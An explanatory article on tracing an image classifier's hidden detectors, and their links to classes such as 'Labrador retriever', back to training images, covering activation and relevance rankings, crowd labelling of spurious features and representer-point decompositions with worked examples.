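# Tracing an Image Classifier's Hidden Features, and Their Links to Classes, Back to Training Images

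## Three questions about one Labrador photograph

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "Labrador retriever". Modern classifiers are mostly neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic governed by millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights come from training on labelled photographs. Between the pixels and the label, the network computes many intermediate numbers. Some of them go up when a recognisable pattern is present, such as a floppy ear, and researchers call the parts of the network that produce them detectors. Researchers can therefore explain a label by finding the detectors that pushed its score up, or the training photographs that gave the network its weights. Training data attribution means scoring training examples by how much each accounts for something the trained model does. Most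 of this work explains final labels. Fewer researchers have looked for the images behind a single detector, or behind the link between a detector and a class.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) proposed tracing an image classifier's hidden features, and their links to classes, back to training images. Most of the article presents visual interfaces for GoogLeNet, a classifier that Google researchers built in 2014, and the running example is a photograph of a puppy and a kitten. In their announcement of the article, Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) explain that the network detects a floppy ear, which raises the probability it gives to "Labrador retriever" or "beagle". Near the end, the article discusses Koh and Liang (2017), who used influence functions, a gradient formula, to estimate how training images affect a prediction. Olah and colleagues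 imagined inspecting the inside of the network in the same way. For the Labrador picture, one could ask which dataset examples most influenced the classification, which "most caused the 'floppy ear' detectors to fire", and which most caused those detectors to raise the Labrador score.

Only the question about the classification had a method behind it, Koh and Liang's. For the two questions about detectors, the article sketched interfaces with one-line captions but gave no method or experiment, since the passage was part of a discussion of future directions. Seven years later, *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) still listed "how patterns in the training data are encoded in model neurons" as future research. Its survey of the field suggests that this was because separate communities, each with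 its own terminology, had studied the parts of an input, the training data and the internal components of a model. A question about the images behind a detector needs both data attribution and component attribution.

### From pixels to detectors

A neural network computes in stages called layers, each taking the previous layer's numbers as input. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026) describes a toy network that sorts pictures into dog, bear or human. An input layer receives the pixels, hidden layers contain units for features such as hairiness and number of legs, and an output layer gives the answer. "Hidden" means only that the layer lies between input and output. In a real classifier, the hidden units come from training rather than from a person's specification, and later units build on earlier ones. For example, *Zoom In* (2020), by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, describes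 a dog-head detector that the network assembles from eyes, snout, fur and tongue.

GoogLeNet is a convolutional network, so each layer runs the same detectors at every position of a grid laid over the image. One detector run across the whole grid is a channel, and its activation at a position measures how strongly it fires there. Olah and colleagues picture a layer's activations as a cube, with two sides for position and the third for channel. They compare "Labrador retriever" with a rival class using the layer mixed4d. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014), which introduced GoogLeNet, gives this layer's size as a 14-by-14 grid with 528 channels, or 103,488 activations for a single photograph. None is negative, because every convolution in the network ends by replacing negative values with zero.

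"Detector" here means any hidden unit, channel or direction in activation space (a weighted mixture of many units) that responds to some visual pattern. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that researchers apply the word "feature" to individual neurons, to directions and to components of larger circuits, and that the ambiguity reflects real disagreement about the right level of analysis. A detector's nickname often simplifies the pattern it responds to. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which appear to differ in the droopiness, length and surroundings of the ears they respond to. Other units respond to unrelated things, such as one in the layer mixed4e, shown in *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), that responds to cats, foxes and cars. A list of images behind that unit would be correct if it contained both cats and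 cars, though it would look like a mistake.

At the end of the network, GoogLeNet averages each of the 1,024 channels of its last convolutional layer over the grid and turns these averages into 1,000 scores, called logits, one per class. A final step, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe logits as the evidence for each class, and point out that a class's probability can rise merely because the alternatives became less likely. A claim that a detector supports "Labrador retriever" is therefore clearer when it is about the logit rather than the probability.

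The network learns its weights from about 1.2 million labelled training images, starting from arbitrary values. Each training step runs a few images through the network and computes a loss, a number that is large when the correct label received little probability. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss would change with each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This step is repeated many times. Although no image is labelled "floppy ear", the network develops a floppy-ear detector because having one lowers the loss on images of dogs.

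Some details of GoogLeNet's training make it harder to say what "this training image" means. Szegedy and colleagues found that training worked very well when the network was shown random patches covering 8% to 100% of a picture, so one photograph of a dog may supply an ear at one step and a patch of lawn at another. They also attached small extra classifiers to two intermediate layers, one of which Olah and colleagues call mixed4d. They added these classifiers' losses to the total with a weight of 0.3 during training, then discarded the classifiers afterwards. Training images therefore shaped the detectors in mixed4d partly through a classifier that the finished network does not contain.

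### What a detector adds to a class

For a detector in the last hidden layer, the link to a class is one stored number, the connecting weight. Write $a_k$ for the activation of detector $k$ on a photograph, $w_{k,c}$ for its connecting weight to class $c$, and $b_c$ for a constant that belongs to the class. The logit is then

$$z_c = b_c + \sum_k a_k \, w_{k,c}$$

and the detector's contribution to the class is its own term in the sum, $a_k w_{k,c}$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ear detector has an activation of 2, a connecting weight of 0.6 to "Labrador retriever" and one of −0.3 to "tiger cat". It adds 1.2 to the Labrador logit and takes 0.6 off the tiger-cat logit. No approximation enters. Zhou, Khosla, Lapedriza and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used the same simple structure to make class activation maps. They project the output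 weights back on to the last layer's grid and so show which regions of the image support the class.

A channel's activation can be a poor guide to its contribution to the network's answer. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, measured both for the channels of ResNet-50, another convolutional classifier, on 50,000 images from the standard ImageNet collection. Contributions can be negative although activations cannot, so a channel that fires strongly may be counting against the answer. At every layer they examined, contributions were also concentrated in fewer channels than activations were. They then grouped channels that tend to contribute together and switched some off. For the class "black widow", removing about 2% of channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely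 unaffected. Across classes, groups based on contributions identified the important channels more reliably than groups based on activations. If a detector fired but mattered little to the answer "Labrador retriever", finding the images behind its firing may therefore do little to explain that answer.

The floppy-ear detectors of the 2018 example sit in mixed4d, well before the end. Three more blocks of convolutions, a pooling step that keeps only the largest values, the averaging step and the final weighted sum come after it, with roughly 4.3 million weights between them by Szegedy and colleagues' count. There is no connecting weight to look up. Olah and colleagues instead multiplied the activation by a gradient, here the rate at which the class's output rises as the activation rises. For a whole channel the contribution is the sum over grid positions:

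$$\sum_{x,y} a_k(x,y) \, \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial a_k(x,y)}$$

In the last hidden layer, the gradient equals the connecting weight, so the two definitions agree. In earlier layers, the gradient varies between photographs because the image determines which units are at zero and which values pass through pooling. The gradient also describes only the effect of small changes. Doubling or removing an activation may switch other units on or off and have an effect that the product does not capture.

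The sources differ somewhat on how much this matters. Olah and colleagues granted that existing attribution methods were probably not quite right. They thought attribution between adjacent layers was well founded, since the mapping there is "essentially linear", and said that attribution from high-level detectors to the output was fairly consistent too, though they based this on their experience with the interfaces and reported no measurement of it. Melander and colleagues call activation times gradient prone to noisy fluctuations. For most of their analyses they used Integrated Gradients, which accumulates gradients along a path of inputs (ten steps, in their case) and yields contributions that sum to the output.

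Replacing the intervening layers with one fixed set of weights can cause a different problem by hiding a real connection. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compute "expanded weights" by taking gradients while ignoring the non-linear steps or replacing them with the nearest linear ones. They give the example of a unit that detects boundaries between coarse and fine texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. High-frequency patterns excite this unit in some contexts and inhibit it in others, so the two effects cancel and the expanded weight suggests no connection. One remedy they list is to take the gradient on a particular photograph, but the result then holds only for that photograph.

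The link from a last-layer detector to "Labrador retriever" is a number that we can hope to divide among training images. The link from a mixed4d detector is harder to trace because it depends on millions of weights and on the one picture being classified. Olah and colleagues asked about this second kind of link.

### What "caused the detector to fire" can mean

The word "caused" in the 2018 proposal has at least three readings, and they can pick out different images.

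On the loosest reading, an image counts if it also makes the detector fire. Anyone can find such images by running a dataset through the network and keeping the images that activate the detector most. They need not have been in the training set. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found a spoon whose colour and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate a fur detector. The spoon helps show what the detector responds to but is not evidence of where the detector came from. They also warn that dataset examples can mix the things that activate a detector with things that merely appear alongside them.

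On a stricter reading, an image caused the firing if it supplied some of the changes that training made to the weights. A finished weight equals its starting value plus a very long sum of small changes, each of which came from particular images. Exact decompositions give evidence of these contributions. The representer point method, for example, divides the last layer's weights among training examples. An image's share can be large even if training would have produced much the same weight without it. With thousands of floppy-eared dogs in the collection, each may have contributed to the detector even though none was necessary.

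The remaining question is whether the image was necessary, that is, whether the detector would differ without it. The direct test is to remove the image, retrain, and compare. Zhang and colleagues note that this leave-one-out method has a long history in statistics and that its main limitation is having to retrain for every data point. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Even the direct test needs care, because networks differ for reasons unrelated to the missing image. Szegedy and colleagues trained seven versions of GoogLeNet, six of them with an identical design, from the same starting weights, but the versions still differed in how they sampled the images and in what order they saw them. A small change in a detector after one retraining could come from either of those differences.

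Some researchers keep resemblance and influence strictly apart. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a text model that retrieves training examples it represents in a similar way, and states that this is "Similarity not causation". *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) complicates the division by showing that similarity scores have an exact counterfactual meaning for a suitably constructed single update to the model. That update is hypothetical, so the result does not show that removing a look-alike image from the actual training run would have changed the detector.

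The question about the detector's pull on the Labrador score has a further complication, because a contribution is a product and an image can act on either factor. Take an ear detector in the last hidden layer and a training photograph of a floppy-eared beagle. Under plain gradient descent with the usual loss, one step on image $i$ changes the connecting weight to class $c$ by

$$\Delta w_{k,c} = \eta \, (y_c - p_c) \, a_k(i)$$

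where $\eta$ is the step size, $p_c$ is the probability the network currently gives to the class, and $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. For "Labrador retriever" the beagle has $y_c = 0$, so the step lowers the weight, and lowers it most when the network had mistaken the beagle for a Labrador. Yet the same photograph may well strengthen the detector itself, since floppy ears are evidence for beagles too. The beagle would then make the detector fire harder on the Labrador picture while weakening what each unit of firing is worth to the Labrador class. Whether it helped or hurt the final score depends on the sizes of the two effects, and someone would have to measure both.

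## Finding the images on which a detector fires

The loosest reading of "caused" counts any image that makes the detector fire. It is also the easiest to investigate, because it needs no record of training. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, call explaining detectors by their top-activating images a "decade-old practice", and researchers still do it. *NeuronEye* (2026), for example, uses such images to illustrate single units in a model that reasons about pictures and text together.

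### Ranking a dataset by activation

Take a floppy-ear channel in mixed4d and run every photograph in the dataset through the network. Each photograph gives the channel 196 activations, one per position on the 14-by-14 grid, but a ranking needs a single number. Achtibat and colleagues describe two common choices, the sum over positions and the maximum:

$$T_{\text{sum}}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x), \qquad T_{\max}(x) = \max_i a_i(x)$$

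where $a_i(x)$ is the channel's activation at position $i$ on photograph $x$. An average gives the same order as a sum, since it only divides by the number of positions. The researcher then sorts the photographs from highest to lowest, keeps the first few, and crops each one to the pixels that can affect the strongest position. Those pixels are the position's receptive field. It grows with depth, so in late layers the crop may remove very little. For that reason, Achtibat and colleagues also trace the activation back to individual pixels and black out the regions that score below 40% of the peak.

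Cropping and masking matter because people are bad at guessing what a channel detects from whole photographs. The top images for one channel included a bird with a bright red spot on its head and a drilling machine throwing off a blue spark. Cropping and masking showed that the channel was responding to stripes on the bird's breast and to hair-like sparks beside the drill. Achtibat and colleagues admit in a footnote that the more striking details had distracted them too.

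The choice between sum and maximum can also change which images are found. A sum favours patterns that spread over much of the picture, such as water, and a maximum favours small ones, such as a bow tie. Nobody knows in advance how large a detector's pattern is. In VGG-16, another convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet, Achtibat and colleagues found a channel for which the sum selected sea scenes and the maximum selected mostly the legs of long-haired dogs. For another channel, the maximum selected bow ties and neckties, while the sum selected round shapes and the colour orange.

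Achtibat and colleagues call the dog legs spurious because the channel matters most to classes such as "scuba diver" and "tiger shark". This seems right about what the network uses the channel for. But the dog legs do make the channel fire, and at one position they do so more strongly than any sea scene.

The images found also depend on the dataset searched. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, which maps a million ImageNet images by their activations, notes that such a map can only show activations that occur in the sample. A narrow dataset can make it hard to tell what a detector responds to. In a classifier of bird species, the top images for two channels nearly all showed whole birds, often of the same species, with many features in common. When Achtibat and colleagues added ImageNet photographs to the search, it became easier to see that one channel responds to red spots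 and the other to a texture of small dots.

### Looking below the top of the list

The top few images are extreme cases, and most of a detector's effect may come from lower activations. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe being able to look across the whole range of activations as a big advantage of dataset images. *Zoom In* does this for curve detectors, which are units in an early layer of GoogLeNet. Images that activate them strongly reliably contain curves in the expected orientation, while images that activate them moderately tend to contain less perfect curves or curves at a slightly different angle. One would expect this pattern from a real curve detector, and it is better evidence than perfect curves in the top images alone.

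A unit that responds to unrelated things is called polysemantic, and its top few images can be seriously misleading. For example, if a unit's activation reaches 10 on cat faces and 8 on cars, and the dataset contains hundreds of cats that score above 8, the top nine images will all be cats. Anyone who looks only at those images will call the unit a cat detector. Drawing a few images from each range of activation would reveal the cars. However, the lower ranges also contain weak and partial matches, so it takes some judgement to tell a poor example of a cat from an example of something else.

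The mixed4e unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars is a real example of a unit with several meanings. *Zoom In* argues that these images have no single explanation, such as a subtle quality that cat faces and cars share. When researchers generate images to activate the unit, they get the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars, with no sign of a common feature. The essay also points out that if a unit with five meanings connects to another unit with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. The link to a class would have the same problem. A single weight from a cat-and-car unit to "tabby" applies to both meanings, and the images that explain the weight may have little to do with half of the images that explain the firing.

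It is unclear how common such units are in GoogLeNet. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and colleagues report that many units seemed to have a consistent meaning when they inspected the whole range of images, but many others did not. They add that a detector can be useful without being perfect, and that its misfires can be interesting in themselves.

### Ranking images by what the detector adds to a class

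To address the dog-leg problem, Achtibat and colleagues rank images by relevance instead of activation. Relevance is a measure of how much a detector contributed to a chosen class. They compute it with an older method called layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the class's score and passes it backwards through the network. A unit $j$ with relevance $R_j$ divides it among its inputs in proportion to what each of them supplied:

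$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{m} a_m w_{mj}} \, R_j$$

Each unit adds up what it receives from the layer above and passes the sum down in the same way, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. For a detector in the last hidden layer, ignoring the class's constant, the result is the activation times the connecting weight, which is the contribution defined earlier. For detectors in earlier layers, this method is an alternative to activation times gradient.

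Concept relevance propagation, Achtibat and colleagues' extension, keeps only the relevance that flows through selected channels. Relevance maximisation then sorts the dataset by a channel's relevance, again using either the sum or the maximum over positions. The researcher can choose any class, whatever the photograph's label, so one could rank a collection that includes beagles by how much the floppy-ear channel adds to "Labrador retriever". Achtibat and colleagues use the class "dog" as their running example. In one photograph, fur contributed more to "dog" than the eye did, although the eye looked more important in an ordinary heatmap because its relevance was concentrated in fewer pixels. They display the 12 image patches on which a fur channel was most relevant to "dog" to show what the channel responds to.

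A small example shows why the two rankings differ. Suppose a later unit subtracts a whisker detector's activation from an ear detector's and outputs zero if the result is negative. A photograph with an ear activation of 5 and a whisker activation of 6 gives an output of zero, so the strong ear activation has no effect through this unit. A photograph with activations of 2 and 0 gives an output of 2. If the ear detector affects the class score only through this unit, the first photograph ranks higher by activation, but the second ranks higher by relevance.

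Achtibat and colleagues measured how much the rankings by activation and by relevance differ. For one strongly firing unit in a ResNet, the correlation between activation and relevance was 0.55. Across the convolutional layers of VGG-16, the top images by activation and by relevance overlapped by less than 0.3 on average, even when both rankings used sums. The overlap in early layers is hard to interpret because a pattern such as red stripes occurs in almost every photograph, and two reasonable rankings could easily have different examples of it at the top.

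One VGG-16 channel responds both to cars and to coarse patterns. Of the ten classes that activate it most on average, eight are vehicles and the others are bananas and artichokes. By relevance, its top three classes are "alligator", "limousine" and "crocodile". On the top alligator photograph, the channel was the second most relevant in its layer, with 5.1% of the total relevance. On the ambulance photograph that activated it most, it came 27th, with 0.8%. The network apparently uses this channel's response to patterns mainly to detect reptile skin, which would be hard to guess from the classes that activate it most.

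Another case began with a photograph of a safe with a watermark across it. When images were ranked by activation, one of the channels responding to the watermark seemed to detect thin white lines, since its top images included spider webs and whiskers. When they were ranked by relevance, the top images showed mostly written characters. Achtibat and colleagues then searched for other classes to which the channel contributes and found similar watermarks on photographs of whistles, mops, screws and can openers. They also zeroed up to 20 of the channels that responded to the watermark, one after another, and found that these channels had helped the network recognise the safe but were not decisive.

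Detectors with similar top images can have opposite effects on the same prediction. Achtibat and colleagues examined four channels that all fire on buttons and keys. On a photograph of a remote control, the two channels for round buttons counted in favour of "remote control", while a channel for keyboard layouts counted against it. On a photograph of a laptop, these effects were almost reversed. An activation ranking could not have shown this, because all four channels fire on both photographs.

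Relevance maximisation seems the better tool for studying a detector's pull towards a class, but the evidence for it has some weaknesses. The authors selected the cases, and they judge activation rankings partly by how well they match relevance. They show that relevance rankings change less than activation rankings when one switches between sum and maximum, but a stable ranking could still be wrong. They acknowledge that it is hard to measure which set of images explains a detector better.

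### Asking people what the images show

Once the images are ranked, someone still has to decide what they have in common. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, asked people to do this on a large scale. They wanted to separate core features, which detect the object itself, from spurious features, which detect things that merely appear with it, such as the fingers in photographs from ImageNet's "band aid" class.

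They took the 2,048 detectors in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 that had undergone adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to fool it. Earlier work had found that people can interpret the detectors of such networks more easily. For each class $c$, Singla and Feizi collected the training images that the network assigned to the class, averaged each detector's activation over them, and multiplied the average by the connecting weight:

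$$IV_{c,k} = \bar{a}_k(c) \, w_{k,c}$$

Singla and Feizi kept the five detectors with the highest average contribution to the class. An earlier method selected detectors whose activation was related to the network's mistakes. Singla and Feizi point out that such a method would miss a network that classifies every photograph correctly by using the background.

For each pair of class and detector, workers on Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, then saw the five images that most activated the detector, out of those the network assigned to the class. They also saw heatmaps of the activation and versions of the images altered to increase it. Five workers judged each pair, and the majority decided whether the detector focused on part of the main object, a separate object or the background. The study covered 232 classes with five detectors each, for a total of 1,160 pairs. The workers judged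 160 pairs to be spurious, and 93 classes had at least one. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five detectors were spurious. These figures may not represent ImageNet as a whole, because Singla and Feizi chose classes with very high or very low accuracy. They may also be too low, because the detectors ranked fourth and fifth were spurious more often, which suggests that more spurious detectors rank below fifth.

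The wording of the question affected workers' answers. In early trials, Singla and Feizi defined a spurious feature as something one could remove without changing the label. Workers then called limbs spurious for the class "dog", because people can still recognise a dog whose limbs are missing. The final version asked whether the feature is part of the object, which makes limbs core. The "spurious" labels in this dataset therefore reflect how people define the object, not how much a classifier needs the feature.

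Singla and Feizi also checked whether five images were enough. For each class and detector, they took the 65 images with that label that activated the detector most, about 5% of the class. For the 160 spurious features, they showed workers the five strongest and five weakest of these 65. In 152 cases (95%), most workers said that the highlighted regions showed the same thing, so Singla and Feizi extended the labels from five images to 65 and built a dataset of 52,521 images with highlighted regions. The check supports that extension, but it covered only images in about the top 5% of each class. A unit that fires on both cats and cars could also pass easily if all 65 images were of cats.

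Researchers can also use the resulting dataset to test classifiers other than the one that supplied the detectors. Singla and Feizi added noise to the highlighted regions and measured how much accuracy an ordinary ResNet-50 lost. For "drake", noise on either of the spurious regions, one of which was water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any of the core regions lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on at least one spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on at least one core feature. Part of the difference may come from the size of the regions, since larger regions receive more noise in total. Singla and Feizi report similar trends after making the totals comparable, but their results vary between classes. For "house finch", at nearly equal total noise, accuracy fell by 60 points with noise on the core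 region and by about 25 with noise on the spurious one.

### Testing a description on new images

If a description of a detector is right, new images that fit the description should make the detector fire. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction*, tested computer-generated labels this way. They trained a ResNet50V2 to sort photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as bedroom, kitchen and highway. Its last hidden layer has 64 units. They ran 1,370 photographs through the network and selected the 29 units that fired on more than half.

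For each unit, Dalal and colleagues divided the photographs into a positive set and a negative set. In one version, the positive set contained every photograph on which the unit reached at least half of its highest activation, which included many more than the top few. People had already annotated the objects in these photographs. Concept induction, a form of logical reasoning, then searched a hierarchy of about two million Wikipedia categories for descriptions that fit the positive photographs but not the negative ones. Each description's score was the fraction of photographs it assigned to the correct set. For one unit, the best 50 descriptions yielded a list of 15 words, including "chair", "ceiling", "lamp" and "window".

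The researchers then downloaded up to 200 Google images for each word and ran them through the network. Eleven of the 29 units fired on more than 90% of the images for their words, ten fired on fewer than 1%, and the other eight fired on between 1% and about 58%. The results hardly changed when they moved the cutoff between positive and negative photographs.

Dalal and colleagues conclude that the presence of the concepts activates the units, but their results do not really support this. They report no control images, so a unit that fired on 100% of its Google images might fire on any image. It is also odd that the units that failed almost never fired on Google images of the objects in the original photographs, since each had fired on more than half of those photographs. Perhaps these units respond to whole rooms or streets, whereas a Google search for "lamp" mostly returns pictures of a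 lamp on its own. Even when a description separated the original photographs fairly well, the unit did not always fire on new images that matched it.

*Letting the neural code speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger design, though it studied models that predict how neurons in a macaque's visual cortex respond to images, not an image classifier. For each neuron, the system captioned images with high and low activations, proposed descriptions of what excites and what suppresses the neuron, generated new images from those descriptions, and ran them through the model. In the visual area V4, images generated from the exciting descriptions drove 96.1% of neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, and images from the suppressing descriptions drove 97.6% below the 5th percentile. Random images did so for only about 10% of neurons. The concept-induction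 study lacked this comparison. The same procedure should work for a classifier's detectors, since they also take in an image and return a number.

A unit with several meanings probably needs several descriptions. *NeuronScope* (2026) found several meanings in single units of language models, and its explanations matched the units' activations more closely than explanations written in a single pass.

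### Why a top-activating image may not be a source

The images that these searches return need not come from the training set. The 12 patches that Achtibat and colleagues used to illustrate fur came from a holdout set, which is kept out of training. The units that Dalal and colleagues studied fired on pictures downloaded after training. A new photograph of a spaniel could activate GoogLeNet's floppy-ear detector more than any image in ImageNet does.

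Searching only the training set, as Singla and Feizi did, guarantees that the network was trained on every image on the list. But the ranking still uses only the finished weights. If two different training sets produced the same weights, a search of any given collection would return the same images for both networks. Relevance maximisation has the same limit, because it too takes the weights as given.

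Achtibat and colleagues infer that the network learned to detect watermarks because they helped it identify several classes. This is plausible as a claim about the training set as a whole, but the ranking cannot show which watermarked photographs led the network to learn the detector. Nor can it show whether the detector would disappear without those photographs, since spider webs and whiskers might have been enough to produce it.

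An image's activation is probably still a rough clue to its influence, because the amount by which training on the image changes a connecting weight depends partly on that activation. But an image can shape a detector and still end up at the bottom of a list ranked by activation. For example, early in training the floppy-ear detector might also fire on a photograph of a brown leather handbag and push the network towards the wrong label. Training on that photograph would then change the weights until the detector no longer responded to it. The photograph would have helped make the detector specific to ears, but its activation in the finished network would be close to zero.

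## Splitting a detector's weight to a class into training images

Finding out which training images supplied a weight requires splitting the weight into their contributions. This is easiest for the weight connecting a detector in the last hidden layer to a class. Yeh, Kim and colleagues proved in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that, under certain conditions, this weight is exactly a sum with one term for each training image.

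### One term per image

Number the training images from 1 to $n$. Let $f_{ij}$ be the activation of detector $j$ on image $i$, and $w_{jc}$ the connecting weight from that detector to class $c$. Let $p_{ic}$ be the probability that the network gives class $c$ on image $i$, and let $y_{ic}$ be 1 if $c$ is the image's label and 0 otherwise. Yeh and colleagues add a penalty on large last-layer weights to the average loss, so training minimises

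$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} L_i + \lambda \sum_{j,c} w_{jc}^2$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on image $i$ and $\lambda$ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. Engineers often use this penalty, called L2 regularisation or weight decay, to keep a network from fitting its training set too closely.

A stationary point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient of this total is zero. With the usual loss for classifiers, $L_i$ changes with the logit of class $c$ at the rate $p_{ic} - y_{ic}$, and the logit changes with the weight at the rate $f_{ij}$. The gradient with respect to $w_{jc}$ is therefore zero when

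$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} (p_{ic} - y_{ic})\, f_{ij} + 2\lambda w_{jc} = 0$$

and moving the weight to one side gives

$$w_{jc} = \sum_{i} \frac{(y_{ic} - p_{ic})\, f_{ij}}{2\lambda n}.$$

Each term in the sum is one image's share of the weight. The penalty pushes every weight towards zero, and at a stationary point the images' combined push exactly balances it. Without the penalty, the formula would divide by zero.

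As in a single training step, photographs labelled "Labrador retriever" raise the weight from a floppy-ear detector to that class, and all others lower it. A photograph's share of the weight is close to zero if the detector barely fires on it or if the network's probability for the class is already close to correct. A photograph of a typical Labrador may therefore account for less of the weight than one of a Labrador half hidden behind a sofa with its ears showing. Because probabilities sum to one, an image's shares across all classes sum to zero. For example, a photograph of a beagle raises the detector's weight for "beagle" and lowers its weights for the other classes by the same total amount.

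Multiplying each training image's share of the weight by the activation $f_{tj}$ gives its share of the detector's contribution on a new photograph $t$. This scales all the shares by the same factor, so the ranking of training images is the same for every new photograph. That makes sense for a single weight, but someone who asks which images made this detector raise the Labrador score on a particular photograph may expect an answer specific to that photograph.

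Yeh and colleagues themselves add up all the detectors and explain the whole logit. Leaving out the class's constant, it is

$$z_c(t) = \sum_{i} \alpha_{ic} \sum_{j} f_{ij} f_{tj}, \qquad \alpha_{ic} = \frac{y_{ic} - p_{ic}}{2\lambda n}.$$

The inner sum is large when the two photographs strongly activate the same detectors, so it measures their similarity. Yeh and colleagues call each image's term its representer value. They call images with positive values excitatory and those with negative values inhibitory.

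### A Labrador and a beagle

Another way to divide up a weight is to follow training step by step. Suppose a network has a single floppy-ear detector and only has to answer "Labrador or not". The weight from the detector to "Labrador" starts at zero, the learning rate is 1, there is no penalty on the weight, and each step uses one photograph. The probability of "Labrador" is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the detector's activation times the weight.

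The first photograph shows a Labrador and has an activation of 2. The weight starts at zero, so the probability of "Labrador" is 0.5 and the step adds $(1 - 0.5) \times 2 = 1.000$. The second shows a beagle and has an activation of 1. The probability is now 0.731, which is too high, so the step subtracts 0.731 and leaves a weight of 0.269. On a test photograph with an activation of 3, the detector contributes 0.807 to the Labrador logit, with 3.000 from the Labrador photograph and −2.193 from the beagle photograph.

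If the beagle comes first instead, when the probability is 0.5, it subtracts 0.500 from the weight. The network then gives the Labrador photograph a probability of only 0.269, so the correction is larger and adds 1.462. The weight ends at 0.962, and the contribution on the test photograph is 2.886, more than three times as large as before, from the same two training photographs.

The stationary-point formula gives a third answer. With $\lambda = 0.25$, which makes $2\lambda n$ equal to 1, only one weight satisfies the equation.

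| How the weight arises | Labrador's share | Beagle's share | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, Labrador first | +1.000 | −0.731 | 0.269 |
| Two steps, beagle first | +1.462 | −0.500 | 0.962 |
| Stationary point, $\lambda = 0.25$ | +0.780 | −0.556 | 0.224 |

The order in which images are seen affects the sums in the first two rows, because each step uses the probability at that moment, but not the stationary-point sum, which uses only the final probabilities. The two kinds of sum can also give larger shares to different images. An easy Labrador image seen early in training gets a large share of the run-based sum, because the untrained network gives it a middling probability. By the end of training, the network may classify it with near certainty, which would make its share of the stationary-point sum tiny.

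In a real training run, each image is used many times, the starting weight doesn't come from any image, and any weight decay shrinks earlier contributions at every later step. The run-based sum describes how the actual weight came about, but it requires a record of the run. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) introduced a method of this kind, TracIn, which uses saved copies of the network from different points in training. The two approaches are closely related. *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers* (2023) treats representer points as one member of a wider family and TracIn as a natural extension of that family.

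None of the three rows shows what would happen without the beagle. If we drop the beagle's term from the stationary-point equation and solve it again, the weight rises from 0.224 to 0.521. This increase of about 0.30 is smaller than the beagle's share of −0.556 would suggest, because the Labrador's share shrinks from 0.780 to 0.521 once there is no beagle to offset. A constituting share is an exact part of the existing weight, but it can be a poor estimate of how much the weight would change without that image. For this reason, *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (Nolting, Schild and colleagues, 2026), which applies the same decomposition to probes trained on gorilla photographs, describes the images as "constituting" the probe's direction.

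### Antelopes mistaken for deer

Most trained networks are not at an exact stationary point of the penalised loss, so Yeh and colleagues keep a network's detectors and refit its last layer with the penalty. They use the original network's probabilities as targets instead of the labels, to make the refitted layer imitate the original. In the formula, $y_{ic}$ then becomes the original network's probability for the class. An image's share is positive if the original network gave the class more probability than the refitted layer does, and the labels matter only through their effect on the original network.

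The first check was whether the sum reproduces the outputs of a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The whole procedure took less than a minute, and the probabilities computed from the sum had a correlation of almost 1 with the original ones on both training and test images. This shows that the refitted layer is a good imitation, although most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The check does not test the shares themselves, since layers fitted with different penalties could give much the same outputs but different shares.

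In another experiment, Yeh and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a set of automobile and horse photographs. A simulated user then inspected the images with the largest coefficients $|\alpha_{ic}|$ for their own label and corrected any wrong labels. This found about as many wrong labels as influence functions did, and retraining on the corrected data gave higher accuracy. However, the coefficient for an image's own label is proportional to one minus the predicted probability of that label, so sorting by it gives the same order as sorting by loss, which doesn't require the decomposition.

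Yeh and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Animals with Attributes, a collection of animal photographs, until it was over 90% accurate. It misclassified 15 of the 181 test photographs of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training photographs were among the most inhibitory images for "antelope". Each showed antelopes but was labeled as another animal, such as a zebra or an elephant. They conclude that the network learned from these photographs to suppress "antelope" when small antelopes appear beside a larger animal. They suggest removing such photographs or allowing several labels per image.

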